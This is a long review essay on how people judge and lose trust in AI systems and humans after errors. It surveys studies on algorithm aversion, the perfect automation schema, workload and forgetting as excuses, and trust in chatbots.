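For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants' first forecasts fell by about 6.5 points for a human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants expected a problem's difficulty for people to matter less for ChatGPT than for a human, but in fact it made almost no difference to ChatGPT. Their revisions also followed the Ability Model. A failure lowered the forecast more if the problem was easy for people, and a success raised it more if the problem was hard.

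Participants could not have known that ChatGPT's failures were spread so evenly, so their forecasts may have been reasonable but wrong guesses. A second experiment tested whether experience would correct them. In it, 117 people chose whether to leave each of 60 problems to a human or an AI, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were blue, and humans solved 78 per cent of these while the AI solved 66 per cent. The other half were green, and humans solved only 23 per cent of these while the AI again solved 66 per cent. The best policy was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI.

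At the end, participants chose a solver for ten more problems of each colour. For some participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the instructions described it as an active agent. In this group, 55 per cent chose the best policy and 34 per cent assigned every problem to the AI. When Dreyfuss and Raux described the same AI as a neutral "black box", 73 per cent chose the best policy and 15 per cent assigned it every problem.

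Projection can therefore cause too much trust as well as too little. Someone who sees an AI do well on problems most people can't solve may conclude that it is better at the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux believe that the black-box description helped because it reduced projection. But people may simply have found the human-like AI more appealing, which alone could have led more of them to give it every task. Either way, most people in both groups found the best policy, so projection did not stop them learning from feedback.

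### Mistakes a person would not make

People may project onto an AI their sense of which questions are alike, as well as their sense of which are difficult. They may then be puzzled when it confuses two questions that seem different to them. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and bringing up children. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one.

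In the paper's example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Telling the parent where in the car to install the seat would be useless, but a person might misread the question that way. Naming the best brand of baby food would be equally useless and a much stranger mistake.

The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which users had asked Dewey the same thing in different words. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a more reasonable mistake than the other. In the experiment, 451 current or expecting parents saw the more reasonable mistakes and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. Trust fell 75 per cent further in the second group. At the end, 39 per cent of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the first group. Few people went on to use Dewey, about 15 (3.3 per cent) in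 the first group and 6 (1.3 per cent) in the second.

The answers were equally useless, so helpfulness cannot explain these differences. These answers were also misleading about Dewey, since parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful, but the parents in the experiment did not know that. If bad chatbots generally give bizarre answers more often, it was reasonable to be more wary after seeing one.

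When a mistake can injure someone, people may care less about whether it was understandable. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 people 48 short sequences of images taken beside railway tracks. Müller had added red highlights by hand to mark the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance in each sequence from 0 to 100.

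The average rating was 95 when the AI found everyone. It fell by 29 points, to 66, when the AI missed someone who was relatively hard to see, such as a person who was far away or partly hidden, and by another 12 points, to 54, when the AI missed someone in plain view. Even when the missed person was among the hardest to see, the rating fell by about 25 points. People made some allowance for difficulty, but most of the drop came from the AI missing a person at all.

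The missed person's location affected ratings more than their visibility did. For hard-to-see people, ratings averaged 36 when the AI missed someone on the tracks within 40 metres of the train, and 82 when it missed someone far away and clear of the tracks. Participants gave these ratings even though the instructions said that the AI could detect people but not judge danger.

This makes the 12-point difference hard to interpret. People who are hard to see are often far away, and the train may still have time to brake. For people on the tracks within 40 metres, the pattern reversed. Misses of people who were hard to see averaged 36 and misses of people in plain view averaged 45, although Müller did not test this difference. The two kinds of miss also tended to happen at different moments. People often looked tiny at the start of a sequence and larger later, so an AI that missed a tiny figure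 was merely slow to find it, whereas an AI that missed a large one had often lost someone it had already found. Participants may have found that loss strange in itself.

### When easy errors made little difference

A larger experiment did not find the expected penalty. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, or on the most complex, which had up to seven boxes and a fork.

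Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. After each bid, the experimenters drew a price at random. Participants whose bid was at least that high paid the drawn price, not their bid, and used the tool. This rule gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth, since they could miss a good price by bidding less or pay too much by bidding more.

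| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error | $0.27 |
| Three errors | $0.24 |
| Five errors | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. Errors on easy tasks did not lower them significantly more than errors on hard tasks (p = 0.16). The estimated difference was about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, but also with a difference of about three cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors.

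The bids were also not very sensitive to errors of any kind. If people had expected the tool to keep making errors at the rate they had seen, and had ignored the effort of writing a prompt, the chance to win 50 cents would have been worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five in ten, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. Because bids responded so little to the number of errors, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks.

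Errors on easy tasks did have some effect on what people said. Participants answered questions before and after the experiment about what they expected from AI, such as whether it made them more productive. Their answers shifted differently depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks (one-sided p = 0.036), though a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The questions were also about AI in general, while the bids were for one tool.

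Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy errors may change people's beliefs without changing what they will pay. This fits their own results but not some earlier ones, in which errors affected people's choices, though no one was bidding money. Madhavan's participants overruled their aid more often after easy errors, and the parents in the Dewey experiment were less likely to choose the chatbot after a strange mistake.

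The type of task may be a better explanation. A hard diagram takes longer to draw than an easy one, but most people could manage either, so they have little reason to excuse the tool for failing at the hard one. They have much more reason to excuse a tool that misses a figure hidden behind a tree or misreads an ambiguous sentence. Such errors are also easier to overlook, whereas the diagram experiment showed people each result and then summarised the tool's record.

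The pattern of errors in the diagram experiment was also easy to learn. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so the failures came close together. Anthis and colleagues distinguish whether a tool's abilities match what people expect (*alignment*) from how sure people are about what it can do (*clarity*). A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it is for. If participants worked out that the tool failed on simple diagrams, its failures may have been odd but predictable.

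People who learned the pattern may even have changed their bids without changing their average. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones. The coloured problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment gave people similar help, and most of them learned to divide the work correctly. In their first experiment, people saw only one result, so they had no pattern to learn. To separate these explanations, Anthis and colleagues propose making errors harder to predict, for example by scattering them at random or tying them to unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

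Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same five easy errors. People who know that AI systems can fail at simple tasks have less reason to be alarmed when one does. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but it held up after they corrected for multiple comparisons. If the result is right, the penalty for easy errors may shrink as AI becomes more familiar. However, the study grouped people by how much they read or watched about AI, not by how much they had used it.

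## Workload, limited resources and forgetting as explanations

A nurse who gives a patient the wrong tablet at the end of a double shift has failed at an easy task, but her colleagues may not conclude that she is bad at her job, because overwork could explain the error just as well. Giving one cause less weight because another plausible cause is present is called *discounting*. Kelley stated it as a general principle in the early 1970s.

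The earlier Bayes' rule example can show how much difference overload should make. Suppose overload raises a weak partner's failure rate from 40 to 60 per cent and a sound partner's from 5 to 30 per cent. A new partner, who again has a 10 per cent chance of being weak, has just failed a task while overloaded.

| What the observer believes | Chance that the partner is weak | Chance of failing the next task |
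|---|---|---|
| There was no overload, or it made no difference | 47% | 21.5% |
| Overload mattered, and it has now passed | 18% | 11% |
| Overload mattered, and it will continue | 18% | 35% |

An observer who knows that a partner was overloaded when it made an error should keep most of their confidence in the partner's ability. But if the overload will continue, the observer should expect more failures than from a partner who failed with no excuse and has a normal workload. The observer may then have good reason not to hand over the next task, even though the overload excuses the last error.

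People may also discount too much, since a nurse can be both overworked and careless. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* reports that people discounted one cause when they learned that another had definitely influenced the event. It suggests that people look for just enough causes to explain an event and ignore the rest. They discounted less when they were more motivated and the experimenters confronted them with their discounting.

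### What the excuse needs

Observers can't allow for a workload they don't know about. Isserow (2024), in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, points out that deadlines and distractions can partly excuse people, but that we are bad at noticing when others face them. Monitoring teammates may help. Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) studied 69 teams of business students, about half of which had a problem with how their work was distributed. In those teams, monitoring one another's performance improved the team's results. The study measured performance, so we don't know whether members also blamed each other less.

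People can see at least part of a colleague's workload, such as a ringing phone or a pile of files, but they can't see how many others are using a chatbot. The company can tell them, but such claims are easy to make. *Who's Sorry Now* gives the recorded message about "heavy call volume" as an example of an apology that carries little or no weight because it is entirely scripted.

Excuses work better when there is evidence to support them. Harkrider (2012), in *If at First You Don't Try, Don't Expect Others to Help You*, studied how psychology students reacted to a teammate who did badly on a very difficult task. Both excuses and signs of effort softened their reactions. In an earlier experiment, Harkrider and Day had found that blaming the task won sympathy for a teammate who had tried but made people angrier at one who plainly hadn't. The excuse in these experiments was difficulty, but people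 would probably react just as badly to a claim of overload from a teammate who clearly hadn't been busy.

The observer must also believe that a heavy load impairs this kind of partner. People know from experience that they make more mistakes when they are busy, but they have less reason to think this of a pocket calculator. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) suggests that people attribute human errors to tiredness or distraction and robot errors to system failure, but its survey did not vary the cause of the error to test this.

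Blaming errors on workload can restore confidence in future work only if the observer expects the workload to ease. *Attribution Theory and Behavior Change*, a paper for nurses, describes a nurse who blames overwork for her declining performance and hopes to catch up when things get quieter. If the ward is always short of staff, her supervisor may accept the explanation and still expect more mistakes.

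### Too many tasks at once

There is direct evidence that people blame a human partner less when that partner is under high mental load. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) gave people short stories that varied how much a character had on their mind. Average blame was about 39 when the load was high and 49 when it was low. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to see an overloaded person as acting from habit instead of planning, and to blame habitual actions less.

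Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019) found something similar with stress in *Responsibility for forgetting*. In their second study, 399 people read about Randy, who promises to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake but drives past the shop because his mind is on a phone call. In the high-stress version, he has just learned that he is losing his job. In the low-stress version, he has learned that he probably won't get a promotion that would have paid for a holiday. Stress accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how much people thought his wife should blame him, compared with about 3 per cent for how much he cared about the errand.

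In the first study, which had 281 participants, stress accounted for only about 5 per cent. The high-stress news in that study was that Randy would probably miss a promotion he needed to help pay his mortgage. Murray and colleagues suspected that some readers thought he had been unwise to count on the money, so they chose a stressor for the second study that he could not have caused. The larger effect in the second study fits the idea that overload is a weaker excuse for someone who brought it on themselves. But the researchers also changed the questions between studies and compared the results only afterwards.

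These experiments measured blame, and a team may blame an overloaded member less without trusting its members more overall. *Building trust in teams engaging less conscientious team members* reports that people find their teammates more trustworthy, on average, when the team shares its workload fairly. Colleagues may forgive an overloaded member's errors and still lose trust in whoever left that member with too much work.

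There is little evidence on whether people accept the same excuse from a machine. The closest experiment is *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, in which 198 people each read six stories about a driver whose mistake led to a crash. The driver was either a human or a machine, and the situation was either simple or complex. People blamed both kinds of driver less in complex situations, so they make some allowance for a machine's circumstances. But a complex situation makes a task harder, which is different from having too many tasks. A direct test would show everyone the same error, and tell some people that the machine was doing ten jobs at the time and others that it was doing one.

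Rosero, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *Two Many Cooks*, proposed an experiment in which people would play the cooking game Overcooked 2 with either a human or a simulated AI teammate. The researchers would vary the load on the team and measure how players saw each other's competence. However, the participant would get busier along with the teammate, so the design could not isolate the effect of the teammate's load.

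People may be right to be sceptical when a machine gives overload as the reason for an error. A busy web service often answers late or not at all, but if it gives a wrong answer, it might well have given the same one when it was less busy. Overload is a more plausible explanation for errors by a robot that has to react in real time, since it may have to move before it has finished processing its camera images.

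### Limited computing or sensing capacity

A colleague who is hard of hearing may write down the wrong phone number in a noisy room. The cause is internal, lasting and mostly beyond her control, so on Weiner's account people should not blame her much but should expect similar mistakes. The same applies to a delivery robot whose sensors cannot detect glass doors. In both cases, people who know the cause can predict when errors are likely. The robot's owner can keep trusting it on the pavement and stop sending it into office lobbies, but may still ask why the company didn't fit a better sensor.

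There is little evidence on how people use such explanations. One participant attributed the tangram robot's freeze to "processing time", but the researchers did not vary what they told people about the robot's computing power. Müller's participants knew that the railway AI could not judge danger, but still rated it more harshly for missing people in danger. They all received the same instructions, so their ratings might have been even harsher without those instructions.

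### Forgetting

Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, ran seven experiments with 6,181 people and found that when a person had a duty to remember, attributing a failure to forgetting usually made others blame them more. Participants thought that the forgetter could and should have prevented the lapse. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder.

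People are more generous about forgotten personal details. The Conversation's *How often do people forget things about one another?* describes research in which people usually came up with an excuse for the person who had forgotten something about them, such as having met too many people lately. They attributed only about one case in five to a lack of interest. Only 8 per cent of the incidents involved forgotten promises and obligations, which may help explain the difference.

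In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues had 240 people read about a man who burns a friend's birthday cake because he is thinking about something else. On a seven-point scale, blame averaged about 5.1 when he could easily have turned his attention back to the cake and 3.7 when his mind was racing and he could not. Whether he was usually forgetful or conscientious made no significant difference to blame. A second study, about a man who misses his bus stop, found the same pattern.

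Further studies by Irving and colleagues suggested that a forgetful character affects blame in two opposite ways. People think a forgetful man has less control over his lapses, which lowers blame, but they also see the lapses as signs of a character flaw, which raises it. The two effects may not cancel out for trust, even if they do for blame. People may blame a forgetful man and a conscientious man equally for a burnt cake and still prefer to leave the conscientious one in charge of the next cake.

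"Forgetting" can mean several things for a language model. The model writes each reply from the text in its *context*, which normally includes the conversation so far and has a maximum length. When a conversation exceeds that length, the software around the model has to cut or summarise part of it, often the oldest messages. A new session usually starts without the earlier conversation, unless the software saves notes and reloads them, as many assistants now do. A model can also fail to use a detail that is still in its context.

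| What "forgot" describes | Does a reminder help? | Will it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague was distracted | Yes, often for good | Perhaps, but not predictably |
| Part of a long conversation no longer fits in the context | Yes, until the reminder is cut too | Probably, in other long conversations |
| A new session started without saved notes | Yes, for that session | Yes, in every such session |
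| The model overlooked a detail still in its context | Often | Perhaps, but not predictably |

"Forgetting" can describe a passing lapse in a person or a lasting limit in a machine. A user who reminds an assistant of their nut allergy and expects it to remember next week, as a friend would, may get a recipe with almonds. A user who knows about the limit can save the allergy in a note. People can also make the opposite mistake. In the tutoring study by Vu and colleagues, a student blamed a human's lapse on AI's poor memory.

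Salem and colleagues compared robots' cognitive mistakes, such as forgetting someone's preferences, with physical ones, such as imprecise navigation. According to *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), which summarises their work, the cognitive mistakes particularly damaged how people saw the robot. *The Pratfall Effect and Interpersonal Impressions of a Robot that Forgets* tested whether a blunder could make a robot more likeable, as it sometimes does for a competent person. People instead had a better impression of a robot that remembered what they told it than of one that forgot, whether or not the forgetful robot apologised.

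*Robotic Companionship* describes a robot called ERWIN that forgot or mixed up some of what participants had told it, and people initially warmed to it. That warmth may not last, and it is different from trusting a robot with a task. The studies compare reactions to a robot's mistakes, but not reactions to different reasons for forgetting. Researchers could test these by telling some people that the robot's memory was full and others that it had suffered a one-off fault.

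### When the observer is busy

Allowing for someone else's workload takes effort, and a busy observer may not manage it. In *On Cognitive Busyness*, Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) showed 47 students seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. For those five clips, half the students saw subtitles giving topics such as her sexual fantasies or a public humiliation, and the rest saw topics such as world travel. Some students also had to memorise the topics.

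Students with no memory task took the topics into account when judging how anxious a woman was as a person. They rated her as less anxious if she was discussing embarrassing topics (7.8 on a 13-point scale) than if she was discussing relaxing ones (10.3). Students who were memorising the topics made almost no allowance for them (8.9 against 9.3), although they remembered them better. The difference in allowance between the two groups only just reached statistical significance, but a second experiment, with a political speech that the speaker had been made to write, gave the same pattern.

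A teammate may therefore know that a partner was overloaded and still blame the error on the partner's ability. Emergencies tend to overload everyone at once, so teammates may be least able to allow for a partner's workload when it is most likely to explain an error. However, the experiments by Gilbert and colleagues tested judgments of personality rather than ability, and participants judged only humans.

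*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) looked at the observer's workload and trust in a machine. The researchers asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map recommended one route, and a human intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Afterwards, the students rated their trust in each source and how demanding they had found the task.

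Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Each extra standard deviation of workload went with a quarter of a standard deviation less trust (β = −0.25). Workload did not significantly predict trust in the officer. Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy students could not spare the effort of judging whether the map deserved trust.

The researchers measured workload but did not vary it, so students who distrusted the map may simply have found the choice harder. The workload questionnaire was also unreliable (it had a reliability score of 0.49, and 0.7 is a common minimum), perhaps because it asked about physical effort in a task done with a mouse. Since students used each source once and did not see it make a mistake, the result does not directly show how people explain errors when they are busy.

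Pearson and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which people with a higher workload relied more on automation. Both findings can be true, because a busy person may trust a system less but still follow its advice for lack of time to check it.

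## Whether machines are judged more harshly than people

Many researchers have argued that people expect machines to work almost perfectly, and so lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late, because the traffic was lighter than it looked. She will probably shrug this off, but if her satnav had chosen the detour, she might hesitate to use it again.

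After an error, a machine can lose more trust than a person without ending up less trusted. If people trusted the machine more to begin with, the larger loss may only reduce their trust in it to the level of their trust in the person. Experiments that measure trust only after the error cannot show whether the machine lost more.

### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task. Students preferred to rely on themselves. When asked about the aids, they favoured automated ones over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. The researchers explained this mismatch by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, which would make an automated aid seem better in advance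 and its errors more surprising.

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) developed the idea into a general model in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*. According to Alarcon (2021) in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, the model predicts that people will be more critical of a decision aid's failures than of a human partner's.

Later work divided the schema into *high expectations* of automation and *all-or-none beliefs*, the view that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that scores the two separately. The scores were only weakly related, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust fell after an error.

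An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Two station managers both expect a new ticket scanner to misread 2 per cent of tickets. The first thinks of reliability as a matter of degree, and she holds her estimate about as firmly as if she had already seen 2 misreadings in 100 tickets. After one more misreading, her estimate rises to 3 in 101, or about 3 per cent. The second thinks a scanner either works perfectly or is broken and misreads half of all tickets, and he gives this one a 4 per cent chance of being broken. After one misreading, he is sure it is broken and expects it to misread 50 per cent. Only the second manager now has a reason to give up on the scanner, although both began with the same high expectations.

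### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether seeing an algorithm err makes people avoid it. In their first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and forecast the class percentile of past students. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. One group practised on 15 students and saw how far off their own forecasts were, another saw how far off the model's were, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

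People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not, although it was the better forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in two studies (410 and 1,036 people) in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made errors almost twice as large as the model's. They found it again with 354 people who chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Pride may still play a part, since people were more willing to bet on the model over someone else than over themselves.

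Across all five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

Confidence ratings followed the same pattern. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.0 among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 among people who had seen neither and 2.5 among those who had practised, but this difference was not significant. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people tolerate errors less from algorithms than from humans.

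The results from their more specific questions are less clear. The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster with people who had seen only the one they were judging. For the business students, the true figures come from the average payments each forecaster would have earned.

| What people estimated | Had seen neither | Had seen this forecaster | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts within 5 percentiles (business students) | 47% | 28% | 18% |
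| Own forecasts within 5 percentiles (business students) | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| States the model would rank exactly, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| States they would rank exactly themselves, out of 50 | 17 | 8 | 2 |

People expected far too much of both the model and themselves at first, and still expected too much after seeing the results. Their loss of confidence in the model was therefore a partial correction. In the airline task, people who had seen the model's forecasts expected about half as many exact answers from it as people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts also cut people's expectations of themselves by about half. The drop was larger for the model only when measured by the number of states people expected it to get exactly right, not as a proportion.

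People who had seen only the model's airline forecasts also expected fewer exact answers from themselves (9, compared with 17 among people who had seen neither). They seem to have blamed some of the model's errors on the task's difficulty, as Kelley's account of attribution would suggest.

People's bets are harder to defend. In the first study, people who had seen both forecasters estimated that 37 per cent of the model's forecasts and 32 per cent of their own would be close enough to earn a dollar, which is about the right gap. Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human, so people who were equally confident in both usually chose the human. Seeing the model err reduced reliance on it by more than the fall in confidence could explain.

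Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point out that people widely rely on algorithms to search the web, check spelling and choose films. Both views can be true if people prefer algorithms until they see them make errors. Dietvorst's participants who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human.

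### The same error from a person and a machine

In the forecasting studies, the human and the model made different errors, and the human's were usually larger. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory made the errors identical, using a game in which the participant lends money to a "runner", who collects boxes in a virtual maze and then sends some money back. The runner was either a person working for the researchers or Nao, a small humanoid robot, but participants watched the same recorded play in both cases.

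The runner did well for two rounds, let the participant down in the next two and did well again in the last. In each bad round it returned only half the loan, for one of three reasons:

- In the ability version, it bumped into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes.
- In the benevolence version, it went for red boxes, whose earnings only the runner could keep.
- In the integrity version, it played as well as before but broke its promise and kept most of the money.

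The results are mixed. In the first experiment (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021, *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions*), the runner sent back too little, with no sign of why, and trust fell equally for human and robot. A later laboratory experiment, described in Alarcon's report, used all three versions. The robot's perceived trustworthiness fell further than the human's after failures of ability and benevolence, but not after failures of integrity. Participants cut their loans to the human and the robot by similar amounts.

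In the next experiment, which was run online, the human lost more trustworthiness than the robot after an ability failure. According to the summary of Alarcon's report, robots lost more than humans, which matches the laboratory experiment but not the online one. Online participants never met their partner, which may have affected the result, but the experiments did not test this.

Two further papers from the same group also disagree. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, found that the effects of the three failures did not depend on whether the partner was human, and that people lent more to the robot over time. The study had only 44 participants, roughly seven for each combination of partner and failure, so it could have missed even a large difference. Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Differential biases in human-human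 versus human-robot interactions*, found differences between human and robot partners in ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, but none in what people did with their money. Dzindolet's students, by contrast, said they favoured automated aids but neglected them in practice.

Whether people react worse to a robot's failure or a human's also depends on the kind of failure. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* reports that people's positive feelings dropped more when a robot failed through lack of ability than when a human did, but dropped more with a human partner after failures of integrity or benevolence.

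In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024), participants in an online experiment judged simulated medical X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included errors, then was perfect again. People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and later recovered, and people were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans.

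This result suggests one reason why earlier comparisons disagree. People can seem to overtrust a machine when it is compared with a novice and undertrust it when it is compared with an expert, even if they treat its errors the same way. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title phrase for a pattern in which people trust AI less than human experts throughout, but their trust in both falls and recovers in the same way after a failure.

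Other comparisons also found similar reactions to human and machine failures. Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, gave some participants a mostly male shortlist of job candidates, which suggested bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less overall, but reacted to the suspect shortlist the same way whether it came from a human, a machine or both together. Kox (2025) found no difference between human and robot partners in how well explanations repaired trust.

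The clearest support for the perfect automation schema comes from a 2016 study by de Visser and colleagues, described in Alarcon's report. People guessed the next digit in a pattern, with suggestions from a computer, a human-like avatar or a person. They trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it fell fastest as the suggestions got worse.

### Expectations, learning and excuses

If people do sometimes lose more trust in a machine than in a person, it may be because they expected more of the machine, think it cannot learn from the mistake, or are less willing to blame its circumstances. Writers often merge these explanations, but each predicts that a different change would eliminate the difference.

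| Why the machine loses more trust | When the gap should be largest | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| People expected more of it | When they trusted the machine more before the error | Equal expectations of both partners before the error |
| People think it cannot learn | In forecasts of later performance | Evidence that the machine will learn, or that the human will not |
| People do not excuse it | When an outside cause could explain the error | An error with no plausible outside cause |

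De Visser's result fits the first row, because the computer started with the most trust. The X-ray experiment partly fits it. If people trusted the AI less than the expert from the start, they had no special reason to be disappointed in it. But they trusted the AI more than the novice. If that was also true at the start, the AI should have lost more trust than the novice after the errors, and it did not.

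High expectations also explain less than they first appear to. A person can expect a lot from a machine and barely change their mind after one error, like the station manager who saw a machine's performance as a matter of degree. The questionnaire results suggest that people lose trust sharply when they see an error as proof that the machine is broken. Alarcon's online experiment gives this some support, because people with stronger all-or-none beliefs thought the robot much less benevolent after it let them down. It is odd, though, that a belief about how well machines work would affect judgements of whether a robot means well.

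The learning explanation is about stability, in Weiner's sense. A person who misjudges one applicant may do better with the next, but a fixed formula will keep making the same kind of error. Dietvorst and colleagues note that earlier writers had proposed this difference as a cause of algorithm aversion, and they asked participants to compare the model with the human on several qualities. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), average scores for learning from mistakes were between 3.7 and 3.9 in the four studies that included the question. Scores for getting better with practice were almost the same. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

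These ratings show that people held the belief, but not that it led them to reject the model. The researchers did not vary what they told people about learning, and they presented the comparison as exploratory. The belief may also have had little effect, because people got no feedback during the forecasts that set their pay and so had no further mistakes to learn from.

The belief that human forecasters would improve was not very accurate in this setting either. In the study where all 206 participants practised with feedback, their average error fell only slightly, from 29.1 percentiles during practice to 28.6 afterwards. The model's average error was 22.6 both times.

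Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people might accept algorithms more readily if someone convinced them that models can learn or that humans cannot. Researchers could test the first idea by showing everyone the same errors by the same model, but telling some people that its makers update it after every result and others that it never changes. They would also have to measure trust before the first error, because a model that learns may sound more advanced and so be trusted more from the start. If both groups start with equal trust and those told that the model learns then lose less, the belief that it can learn affects how people respond to its errors. Those people might lose more trust if the model repeats an error it has had the chance to correct.

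Excuses are the hardest of the three to study, because observers can nearly always think of one for a human, even if nobody mentions it. A person who guides a runner into a wall may be tired, distracted or new to the controls. A test would need to vary both the type of partner and whether there is an excuse, for example by showing the same misread X-ray as either sharp or badly blurred. If people excuse only humans, they should judge the human less harshly when the image is blurred, but judge the machine the same either way. The experiment on human and automated drivers came close to this design, and people blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was complex.

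Edwards and Edwards, in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, examine whether people explain a robot's behaviour the way they explain one another's. People tend to attribute each other's behaviour to personality and neglect the situation. If they do this equally with robots, they are not singling machines out when they fail to excuse a robot's error by its circumstances.

Alarcon interprets the trust game differently, arguing that the result depends on how much people can see of the cause of a poor return. The robot lost more trust than the human only when people could see a reason in the play, such as the runner bumping into buildings or choosing red boxes. On this reading, when the runner just sent back too little money, people saw no behavior they could interpret using their ideas about machines. This fits the first experiment and the laboratory one, but it does not explain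 why the human lost more trust online.

### From decision aids to language models

Most of this evidence comes from aids that do one narrow job. Similarly, Langer (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, says that research comparing trust in humans and machines comes mainly from traditional uses of automation, where people judge a system by its accuracy and efficiency. Dietvorst's model produced only a percentile, whereas a user of a language model can ask it for reasons, point out a mistake and get a corrected answer.

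Someone who corrects a chatbot and sees it do better in its next reply may reasonably think that it has learned. That would greatly weaken the old contrast between a person who improves and a formula that does not, though the contrast could return if the chatbot made the same mistake the next day.

People's expectations of machines may have changed too. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* applies the perfect automation schema to ChatGPT, whose early users often trusted its output although it sometimes invented references. But it also suggests a different reason for their trust, which is that they stood to gain so much from using ChatGPT. Many people have since learned that chatbots make things up, and this may soften their reaction to errors. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who kept up with news about AI reacted less strongly to errors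 on easy tasks.

*Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, a small study by Dreslin and Baweja, cannot show whether machines are judged more harshly than people, because nobody in it judged a human's answers. It analysed 46 comments that eight employees of a US national laboratory made in 2023 on a language model's answers. The employees spotted an error the researchers had planted and several unplanted ones, and one wrote that the earlier mistakes meant they "can't trust this model". Dreslin and Baweja conclude that people are quick to blame machines and more forgiving of one another, but the comparison is an assumption, since the same employees might have been just as severe with a colleague.

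The tutoring experiment by Vu and colleagues made that comparison and found no consistent difference, though it was based on only ten mistakes. In the 2026 experiment that swapped the roles of a human user and an AI system, people blamed the human more. Neither result suggests that people always judge AI more harshly, though blame and trust are different.

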